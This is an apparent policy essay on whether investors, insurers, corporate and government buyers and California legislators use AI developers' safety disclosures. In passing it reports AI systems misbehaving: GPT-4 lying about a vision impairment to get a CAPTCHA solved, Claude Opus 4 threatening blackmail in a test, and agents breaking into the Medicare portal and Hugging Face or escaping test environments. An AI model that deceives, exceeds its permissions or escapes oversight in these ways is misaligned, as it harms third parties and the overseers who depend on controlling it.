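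In its August risk report, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. This is consistent with the filing, because the report assessed the models that existed in July, while a prospectus covers anything that might hurt the company later. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise said that the risk from current models was low, but put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

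The company also has different incentives in writing each document. It uses a risk report to justify continuing its work, so it has a reason to make the danger look manageable. In a prospectus, warning too much is safer, because investors can sue if the company leaves out something important. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If a misleading statement cost buyers a tenth of that, they could in principle claim about $8 billion, roughly 8,000 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

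Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the company's IPO filing too reassuring. He writes that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The length of the filing's risk section isn't much evidence of alarm either, because companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as IPO expert Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

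Another objection is that a prospectus describes risks to investors rather than to the public. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else. Anthropic's risk reports already partly serve this purpose, although the public has no right comparable to investors' to sue over omissions.

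The filing gives investors one practical reason to read a safety framework. Anthropic says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A threshold in the framework could therefore affect when a product starts earning money.

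### What buyers and analysts looked for

At least one investment analyst knew about the safety documents. An interview with Harrison Rolfes of the research company PitchBook, in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, mentions Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and risk reports, but it advises investors to look in the S-1 for information on safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. In his June research note, *Anthropic* (2026), Rolfes asked what the prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion. The note's headings cover the business, the valuation and the race to list, but don't mention safety.

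Private backers are harder to study. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed, and people investing on that scale can ask for documents that the public can't see. Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had taken questions from would-be investors in San Francisco before the prospectus came out. The risk that made the news was public hostility to AI. Investors may also have asked about evaluations, but such meetings are private, so little can be inferred from the lack of public evidence about what backers read.

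The warnings didn't stop people from buying the shares. Anthropic (2026) had expected a price of $70 to $78 but set it at $83. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, even though the Nasdaq index fell 2.3 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The price doesn't show whether investors read the warnings and decided that the likely profits were worth the risk, had heard them all before, or never opened the filing. Anthropic also set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). The low download figures for ordinary company reports suggest that few of these investors will have studied the filing.

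Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* that OpenAI filed confidentially in June for its own IPO. Once its prospectus is public, investors will be able to compare how two developers describe the same dangers under the same legal rules, which they can't do with system cards.

### Share prices after Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In 2026, Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and instead gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing. Shares in software and cybersecurity companies fell sharply that week. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* attributes the sell-off to Anthropic's disclosure of what the model could do.

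Selling shares in security companies makes more sense if investors expected AI to replace the companies' products, so it probably wasn't a judgement on safety. If investors had expected a wave of AI-assisted attacks, they might have bought the shares, since frightened customers would need more protection.

An earlier fall in share prices supports that reading. In March, after information leaked about a new model Anthropic was developing, CrowdStrike's shares fell 6.0 percent before the market opened, Zscaler's 4.7 percent and Palo Alto Networks' 4.6 percent. Digital Today attributed the falls to fear that AI companies would take customers from security vendors. Investors were reacting to a leak, so they didn't need a system card to prompt them.

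They may also have misjudged the threat. CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* argues that most of what security vendors do, such as protecting networks and identities, has little to do with finding software flaws. It adds that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had joined Project Glasswing. Capital Brief called the phrase "too dangerous to release" a "lovely piece of marketing copy". A reader who takes a safety warning for advertising will use it to judge the product and ignore the danger.

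Anthropic wasn't listed at the time, so its own share price reaction couldn't be measured. Now that it is listed, a better test would be possible, but only if the company published safety news separately from a launch. When a card comes out with a new model, any change in the share price reflects investors' views of both the model's risks and its sales. If Anthropic instead corrected an existing card to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk, on a day with no other news, a fall in its shares compared with those of similar companies would suggest that investors had noticed.

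### How an insurer sets a price

An insurer deciding whether to cover a company's use of AI has to estimate how often something will go wrong and how much each failure will cost. It also has to charge enough to pay for its staff, its profit and years with unusually high claims. In simplified form:

premium = chance of a claim × average cost ÷ share of premiums that pays claims

Suppose a retailer's AI agent approves refunds, and each year there is a 2 percent chance of a mistake costing $1 million. If the insurer spends 60 percent of its premiums on claims, the annual premium is 0.02 × $1,000,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $33,300.

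The underwriter, who sets the policy's terms, might ask which model the retailer uses, what the agent can do without permission, who checks its work and what has gone wrong before. If the retailer shows that an employee approves every large refund, and this halves the chance of a claim, the premium falls to about $16,700. If the retailer can't answer, the underwriter could charge more, lower the policy's limit (the most it pays out) or exclude refunds made by AI.

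A system card could help with the estimate. If the agent faced 1,000 prompt injection attacks a year, the failure rates in OpenAI's tests imply that about two would succeed against GPT-6 Astra and 38 against its predecessor. But the retailer's checks could matter more than the model, since a successful attack does little damage if an employee stops the refund.

### Exclusions and specialist policies

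Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI by default. Many older policies didn't mention AI, so they might pay for an AI-related loss that the insurer had never considered. The industry calls this "silent AI" coverage. The law firm Fenwick describes insurers narrowing this coverage before 2026 renewals, sometimes through revised definitions that are easy to miss.

According to The Decoder, AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected claims related to generative AI to increase. The Decoder also cites a company suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated summary. *The coverage gap* explains that Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published forms in January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

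When several insurers change different policies, a customer can end up with no coverage for a particular loss. If an AI agent deletes a client's records, the cyber insurer might refuse to pay because nobody hacked anything, while the professional liability insurer might cite its new AI exclusion. Fenwick calls this "gap risk".

A blanket exclusion also removes an insurer's reason to read about individual models such as Claude and GPT, since it won't pay for harm from any generative AI. Insurers that sell AI cover have more reason to read about them, and Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake* (2026) describes several that have found particular niches. The last column of the table is inferred from the kind of loss each insurer covers.

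| Insurer | Speciality | Information that would help set the price |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Drift, when a model's performance changes over time | The customer's own performance records |
| Armilla and Lloyd's | Hallucination, when a model invents information | Error rates on the customer's task |
| Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | Intellectual property and professional errors | Sources of training data, and contracts |
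| Coalition | Deepfakes | How staff confirm payments |

Most of this information has to come from the customer. A system card might report a general hallucination rate, but a hospital and a travel agent using the same model would face very different claims.

Testudo, another specialist, recently launched a policy for losses from generative AI. Its chief executive told S&P Global that many insurers don't realise they could be exposed to claims such as those alleging that chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves. Standards could give insurers some of the information they lack. Under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, auditors test the agent, and insurers can use the results in their decisions. An underwriter that has test results for the system it is insuring has less need to read about the underlying model.

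### Whether insurers use safety documents

A search of the insurance press, law firms' guides to exclusions, and descriptions of specialist AI policies turned up no insurer that says it uses published system cards, safety frameworks or risk reports. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey, used insurers' public materials and two catalogues of security threats to compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Insurers rarely publish their reasoning, so underwriters may still read system cards before setting a price.

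Arguments for using such documents are easier to find. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that insurers demand model documentation and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. This recommendation is not evidence that any insurers have done so.

There is much clearer evidence that insurers noticed Anthropic's prospectus. In *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, Sellers (2026) reports that a cyber insurance executive at Liberty called the prospectus's warning about catastrophe "a signal". Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* presented the filing as a message to insurers. Anthropic had been publishing warnings about catastrophic risk for years, but the prospectus also discussed insurance.

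### Cover for the developers themselves

Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. It also said its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company has also promised to pay certain legal costs for some customers, with no upper limit. Shaping Tomorrow reports that the largest buyers of AI insurance can't get as much cover as they want and that some are considering insuring themselves.

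Anthropic could pay its own losses for a long time. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count, so another loss the size of the copyright settlement would use little more than 1 percent of that. But a developer that pays its own losses has no underwriter who can demand evidence or refuse to renew a policy.

Insurers who cover directors and officers may have the strongest reason to read a developer's safety documents. These policies pay when shareholders sue a company's leaders, and Sellers notes that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for them. If a system card contradicted a reassuring statement in a prospectus, a shareholder's lawyer could point to the contradiction, so an underwriter would benefit from comparing the documents first.

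### Losses too large to price

Insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 a year, and more than 130 would be very rare. It would be fairly safe with $130 million to pay claims.

Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a flaw in it causes all of them to claim. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the model fails. The $130 million would cover 1.3 percent of that. According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims that all stem from one AI company's mistake.

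Insurers cover large correlated losses from hurricanes because they have long records of storms and can spread their business across different coasts. But AI customers mostly use the same few models, and no insurer has data on how often a frontier model causes a catastrophe. A risk report that rates the danger as "low" isn't enough, because an insurer needs a number to set a premium.

Shareholders can't lose more than they put in. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of an accident that bankrupts it and does $10 trillion of damage to other people, the expected loss is $10 billion for shareholders and $100 billion for everyone else. Even an investor who read all of the developer's safety disclosures and estimated the odds perfectly would have a financial reason to count only the $10 billion. A share price couldn't usefully reflect the risk of human extinction at all, since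 nobody would be left to collect on a bet against the company.

### How liability could change the incentive

Changing who pays for harm caused by AI could give investors and insurers more reason to read safety disclosures. Under ordinary negligence rules, an injured person generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. An insurer would want to know whether the developer had run every test it promised, because skipping one could lose the developer a lawsuit. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, as the owner of a tiger may have to if it mauls someone. The insurer would care less about whether the developer had followed its framework and more about how likely the model was to cause harm.

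Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports growing support for holding AI companies strictly liable, but warns that this might not work and could restrict open-source development. Strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that pays for its customers' mistakes would want more control over how they use its models.

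Insurers are evidently watching the debate. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November, Sellers (2026) suggested in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company's position on liability might matter most to insurers. But greater liability could give insurers less reason to read safety disclosures if they responded by excluding more from coverage.

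Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring developers to carry insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power plants, though the government might have to cover the largest losses. To set a price, an insurer would need evidence about the developer's models, but it could demand the unredacted risk report as a condition of cover and would then have little need for the public one.

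## Business and government customers

Companies and government agencies that buy AI models can refuse to sign a contract until the seller provides the documents they want. Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to request a model or system card when they buy a large language model. But no agency or company is known to have chosen or rejected a model because of what its card contained. Buyers seem to care mostly about capability, price and the protection of their own data.

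### Where a system card could enter a purchase

Businesses rarely publish their purchasing rules, but some government bodies do. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, describes a purchase from planning to renewal. Officials first assess how the system could affect privacy, civil rights and security. They then tell sellers what to submit, write the contract, test the system before using it, and monitor it afterwards.

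A freight company buying an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices would probably go through similar stages with less paperwork. The last column of this table lists possible uses of a card, not documented ones.

| Stage | What the freight company would mainly ask | What a system card could add |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Who can see the invoices, whether the seller trains on them, and which security certificates it holds | How well the model resists instructions hidden in an invoice |
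| Contract | Price, reliability, liability and ownership of data | Test results that the seller could promise to maintain |
| Testing | How many invoices the agent pays correctly | Rates of failures too rare to show up in a small test |
| Renewal | Cost, complaints and cheaper rivals | Whether the latest model does worse on any safety test |

The Energy Department lists eight items for officials to put in a solicitation. One is "model documentation and transparency disclosures", which could include a system card. The others include minimum accuracy, a plan for testing bias, the origins of the data, and security certifications.

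A certificate saves the buyer work because an auditor has already done the checking. For example, a company that meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, has procedures for handling risk, but this doesn't show that any particular model is safe. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), who work for the business software company Red Hat, argue in *Blueprints of Trust* that certificates and system cards could complement each other. They say the weaknesses listed in a card could inform the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. They also propose giving each known AI hazard an identifying number, as the software industry does for security flaws. The freight company's security team could then look up whether the seller had fixed a particular problem without rereading the card.

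A card could be most useful at the testing stage. Suppose the freight company runs the agent on 300 old invoices and it never pays the wrong account. An agent that made this mistake on 1 percent of invoices would pass such a test only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the company can be fairly confident that its agent's error rate is below 1 percent. But an agent that made the mistake once in 1,000 invoices would pass 74 percent of the time. Developers can test on a much larger scale. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra used more than 54,000 tasks, enough for a 95 percent chance of catching a failure that happens once in 18,000 tasks. But those were OpenAI's own coding tasks, and a model may behave differently when paying invoices.

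The model card available when a customer signs a contract may be out of date by renewal. Developers release new models so often that a customer with a one-year contract could easily be using one that didn't exist when it signed. The Energy Department requires sellers to disclose material updates to a model, so its officials would at least know when to look for a new card.

### What decides the choice of model

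No independent survey seems to have asked buyers whether they read system cards. The nearest evidence is a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku. It found that 55 percent had switched model providers at least once, mainly to cut costs, and 81 percent expected to use two or more providers in 2026. Dataiku promotes tools that make switching cheaper, so it has a commercial interest in these findings.

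If the figures are roughly right, business customers are able to leave a developer, which is a condition for disclosure to work. But a company that uses two providers can also move work from one to the other without telling either why.

Advice for buyers is consistent with the survey. Gartner's *How to Evaluate LLMs Amid Disruptions Like DeepSeek* recommends judging models on their type, performance and cost-efficiency. The research firm Verdantix says business customers need data privacy, security, compliance and guaranteed service levels.

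AI Time Journal's *How to Choose an LLM Vendor in 2026* goes as far as suggesting a scoring formula:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Capability | 30% |
| Price | 20% |
| Terms for handling data | 15% |
| Reliability | 15% |
| How the seller retires old models | 10% |
| Deployment options | 10% |

Safety disclosures get no weight in the scoring. Suppose a buyer gave them 10 percent and reduced the other weights in proportion, so that capability fell from 30 percent to 27 percent. If the buyer scored each criterion from 1 to 5, a model that was one point worse on capability would need to be 2.7 points better on safety disclosures to make up for it. Even a buyer that read every disclosure carefully would therefore usually pick the more capable model.

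None of this advice shows what buyers do, and the formula comes from a single trade publication. Some advice also favours reading safety documents. In August 2026, eWeek told purchasing teams to request current evaluation results, independent tests where available, and explanations for material changes to safety commitments, though a buyer would have to notice a change before asking about it.

### Model cards and downloads

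*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied documentation and users' response to it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, using 32,111 model cards that were on the site in October 2022. The study found that 43 percent of models had a card, but those models received 90.5 percent of downloads. The average card had 191 words, while the average frontier system card is about 160 times as long. About 74 percent of the cards had a section on training, but 17 percent had one on the model's limitations.

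The link between cards and downloads may exist because cards attract users or because developers write more about models that people already use. To test whether cards attract users, Liang and colleagues added detailed ones to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the cards, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged almost 600 words. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, using 92 similar models as a control group.

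| Cards added in | Number of models | Change in weekly downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% | -1.5% to +5.9% |
| Week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

In the first batch, downloads of the control models rose by 2.4 percent, so the new cards had no visible effect. In the second, downloads of the control models did not change significantly, so the cards seem to have helped. The average increase across all 42 models was about 12 percent.

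The small sample is a likelier explanation for the difference than the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch. A few unusual models could greatly change an average of 16. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models were exposed to it too.

A much larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), compared 66,909 Hugging Face models on 31 features, such as the length of the model card and the size of the model. The most popular tenth had longer cards, more code examples and more links to code and research papers than the bottom 80 percent. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a statistical model based on these features would rank the more downloaded one higher about 86 percent of the time.

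This study didn't change any model cards, so it shows a correlation rather than a causal effect. It also left out models with fewer than two user "likes", which removed 93 percent of those that had passed the earlier filters. The results describe differences among models that had already attracted some attention.

Neither study shows that customers of frontier developers reward safety. None of Wu and colleagues' 31 features measures what a card contains about dangerous capabilities or safeguards. Liang and colleagues compared a detailed card with almost no card, so the extra users may have wanted just the instructions. Many Hugging Face cards would have given them little information about safety anyway. In a later sample of 100 cards, Mamirov and colleagues found that more than 90 percent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while over 80 percent left out interpretability,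 meaning how to understand why the model produces a given output.

Downloading a model is also different from buying access to one. Hugging Face downloads are usually free, and the counts include automatic retrievals by other software. Companies mostly can't download the frontier models they pay for, and nearly all of those models already come with some kind of card. Nobody appears to have run a more relevant experiment, in which researchers would give purchasing teams two versions of a system card that differed in only one safety result, such as how often the model ignored its instructions, and check whether the teams' choices changed.

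### What federal agencies have to ask for

The US government should be a better test than a private company, since it buys on a large scale and has a responsibility to the public. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, set out its current rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). He told agencies to request four things when buying a large language model: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs.

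Agencies are supposed to use these documents to help check that the models they buy are truthful and ideologically neutral, as President Trump's executive order on "woke AI" requires. An agency can request more, such as the results of bias tests, but Vought wants such requests to focus on the same two principles. An official could follow these rules without reading a card's chapters on biological weapons and loss of control.

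A footnote in the memo lets an agency use the documents more widely to judge offers if it includes relevant factors in its solicitation. For instance, an agency could announce that a fifth of the marks would depend on safety testing, and then score each seller's card. There is no public sign that any agency has done so.

The rules also leave out some of the most sensitive uses. They don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there where feasible. The Energy Department has so far exempted its contracts with the outside organisations that run its laboratories. Many agencies buy through resellers, so what they receive can depend on whether the developer cooperates.

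It is too early to expect much evidence of results. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The Energy Department issued its letter on 8 May, and the Pentagon sent its buyers templates on 20 October, although both may have taken earlier steps. The templates include instructions on which documents sellers must submit, and officials can adapt them to the risk of each purchase (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

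The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, relies more on testing and notification. Its new clause for AI contracts took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's guardrails. SB 53, by comparison, gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially changed safety framework. The government can also run its own tests, including for safety, and suspend use of the model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

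An agency that uses these powers may learn more about the product it bought than it would from a system card. But officials could still neglect to run the tests, and a reseller can't report a change that the developer hasn't told it about. Contractors must also provide documentation and testing methods on request, but these still relate to the "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

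The clearest case of the government dropping a frontier developer arose from a dispute over how its model could be used, not from a system card. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, all federal agencies received an order in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Defense Department, which had reportedly insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic lost a customer because it kept limits on the use of its model, so in this case caution hurt its business rather than helping it.

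GSA considered similar terms for other contractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that an early draft of the clause would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA withdrew that demand in June, and its draft at that time also let contractors omit trade secrets from the required documentation. Even a buyer as powerful as the US government may therefore have to accept incomplete evidence.

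### When buyers' risks match the public's

Buyers have a good reason to pay for safety when they would bear the cost of an accident themselves. Suppose the freight company can save $50,000 a year by choosing a cheaper model, but the cheaper model has a 6 percent annual chance of paying a fraudster $2 million, compared with 1 percent for the safer one. The extra expected loss is:

(0.06 − 0.01) × $2,000,000 = $100,000 a year

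This is twice the saving, so the company should buy the safer model even if it cares only about its own money.

Now suppose the two models are equally good at paying invoices, but the cheaper one is more likely to help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The terrorist can use that model whether or not the freight company buys it. Choosing the safer model would cost the company $50,000 a year and barely change the risk to anyone. If a thousand customers left together, they might persuade the developer to add a safeguard, but each would save money by staying while the others left.

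Some customers would prefer weaker safeguards. A filter designed to stop bioweapons may also block a drug company's legitimate research questions. The company could read system cards closely to choose the model with the fewest restrictions.

Buyers' interests overlap most with the public's when AI agents exceed their permissions. An agent that tends to get round controls could misuse its owner's bank account or break into a stranger's server. Anthropic put the rate of such behaviour in its internal use of Mythos 5.1 at under 0.01 percent of completions. If a customer's agents produced a million completions a month and the rate was just under that limit, the customer could have almost 100 cases a month. Buyers therefore have a practical reason to read the card's section on agents' behaviour.

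The overlap is still only partial, because an agent can serve its owner by breaking someone else's rules. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, it was trying to finish its research task. A customer whose agent did something similar might get the data it wanted and never ask how the agent obtained it.

Buyers can also protect themselves without making the model safer. The freight company could require an employee to approve every payment over $5,000, which would probably be easier than persuading a developer to retrain its model. That would limit the company's losses but wouldn't protect other people who encounter the same model. A software company's agents are harder to restrict because they may need to run code and use the internet. The company therefore has more reason to choose a model that stays within its permissions, which would benefit everyone else too.

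## Legislators, enforcement officials and courts

Legislatures, unlike customers, can change the rules for every developer. Some legislators and their staff use safety documents, and in 2026 the incidents that developers had disclosed helped persuade California politicians to propose much tougher rules. Enforcement has lagged behind, with no publicly known lawsuit under SB 53 and no known court order requiring a developer to follow its safety framework.

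### Sixty parliamentarians and a missing model card

The best-documented case of legislators confronting a developer over its disclosures concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released in March 2025 without a model card. In July 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report, including safety evaluations, on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing its models' risks, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

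| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google makes the model available free of charge and publishes nothing about safety testing |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | A Google product manager tells TechCrunch there is no card because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that the card is missing and that Google won't say whether British or American government testers had the model |
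| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page card that doesn't mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Google adds a reference to outside testers but doesn't name them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report, still without names |
| 29 August | Fortune reports on a letter from 60 UK parliamentarians, and Google replies |

Much of this timeline comes from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, the activist group that published the letter. PauseAI accuses Google of breaking two of its Seoul commitments. The first was to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and the commitment as PauseAI quotes it sets no date for publishing the results, which may be why PauseAI says only that Google violated its "spirit". The second accusation is stronger, because Google had agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments were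 involved and so had to tell the public even if they weren't. The Seoul text let companies withhold sensitive commercial information, but the name of a government tester doesn't seem to qualify.

The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they did their work. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI", the AI Security Institute. Google thus named one tester but didn't say when the testing took place. It separately acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after its release. Nolan's article misdates the Seoul summit to February 2024.

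Whoever drafted the letter had evidently read the card, because they objected to its lack of substantive detail about external evaluations. It is less clear how many of the 60 signatories had read it. A parliamentarian could have signed after reading only PauseAI's briefing, which is short and much easier to follow than a model card.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 has 26 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, but The Midas Project still had to ask which evaluations applied to a later upgrade. Google isn't known to have credited the letter with any change in its disclosures. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed a month after the letter, could explain the longer card at least as well. The law's deadline for transparency reports would probably apply to any free public release, whatever the company calls it, but the reports don't have to name outside evaluators or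 say when they did their work.

The law's definitions matter because companies had been deciding for themselves what their promises covered. In 2025, Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

### What California's legislators cited

Before a California committee votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis for the members. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, cites two system cards. One is OpenAI's card for GPT-4, which describes the model trying to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and claiming to have impaired vision. The other is Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which the analysis cites with a page reference for a blackmail test.

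The page reference suggests that staff consulted the card itself. In July they wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer", but the committee's September analysis says only that it "indicated an intent to blackmail" him. The change suggests that staff reconsidered the wording, though not necessarily after rereading the card. Both versions explain that this was an experiment, but neither mentions that the engineer was fictional or that the testers had left the model only one alternative to blackmail. Legislators therefore got a more careful account than most headlines offered, but with some of the same omissions.

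The committee made less use of the card's evidence on biological weapons. In the section on that danger, the staff instead described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise is vivid, but a developer's own tests of a new model would have been more relevant to a bill about what developers should disclose.

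These citations mostly supply background. Safety documents had a bigger influence on the form of SB 53, because legislators took the frameworks and cards that companies already published and made them compulsory. This is good evidence that legislators knew about the documents, but they could have done it without studying any particular result.

### What SB 53 lost and what AB 1 would restore

The committee's two analyses also show how much legislators narrowed SB 53 in the summer of 2025. They did so to address opposition concerns, according to the September analysis. Many of the stronger provisions have returned in AB 1, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, introduced on 7 December 2026.

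| | Bill in July 2025, with committee amendments | SB 53 as passed | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Annual audits from 2030 | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state to work inside large developers |
| Risks from internal use | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Developer must assess a model before using it internally |
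| When loss of control is a reportable incident | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | If it causes death or injury | Expanded to include the incidents of summer 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting | 15 days | 15 days | 24 hours |

Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They dropped a requirement for developers to say when and for how long outside testers had access to a model before release, whether the testers were independent, and what constraints they worked under. Those disclosures would have answered the British parliamentarians' questions about timing and supplied several of the details that Staufer and colleagues found missing from evaluation reports.

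The narrower definition of an incident soon made it unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to tell California that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was physically hurt, so the break-in didn't count as a loss of control under the law. It also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which OpenAI could dispute. Under the July wording, the cost of cleaning up after the hack might have been enough to require a report.

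Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the web page for AB 1, gives as a reason for the bill that much of what the public knows about the recent incidents comes from companies' voluntary reporting, and that accountability can't depend on their willingness to share information. Politicians rarely come closer than this to saying that disclosures prompted a bill. However, these disclosures were incident reports, and several came out only after researchers or journalists had already uncovered the incidents.

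OpenAI had already asked for stricter rules in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, when it said that California should require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, points out that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Its change of position may have been sincere, but it had also just introduced similar safeguards at what it called "great cost", and a law would make its competitors pay for them too.

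Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of it (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include testing models independently throughout their development and giving the state power to shut down dangerous ones in an emergency. They followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on other platforms, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

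A second bill introduced on 7 December, SB 27, goes further than AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that it would limit how much computing power developers can use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models for AI research. The California Department of Justice is co-sponsoring both bills, and some OpenAI employees have publicly supported them. The legislature could still amend or reject either one.

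A developer might conclude that disclosing incidents is risky, because OpenAI published its own and now faces a bill that cites one of them. Mandatory reporting would largely remove the disadvantage of disclosing, since staying silent would be illegal. It would still depend on companies noticing their own incidents, and OpenAI took weeks or months to discover some of those it reported.

### What enforcement officials can do

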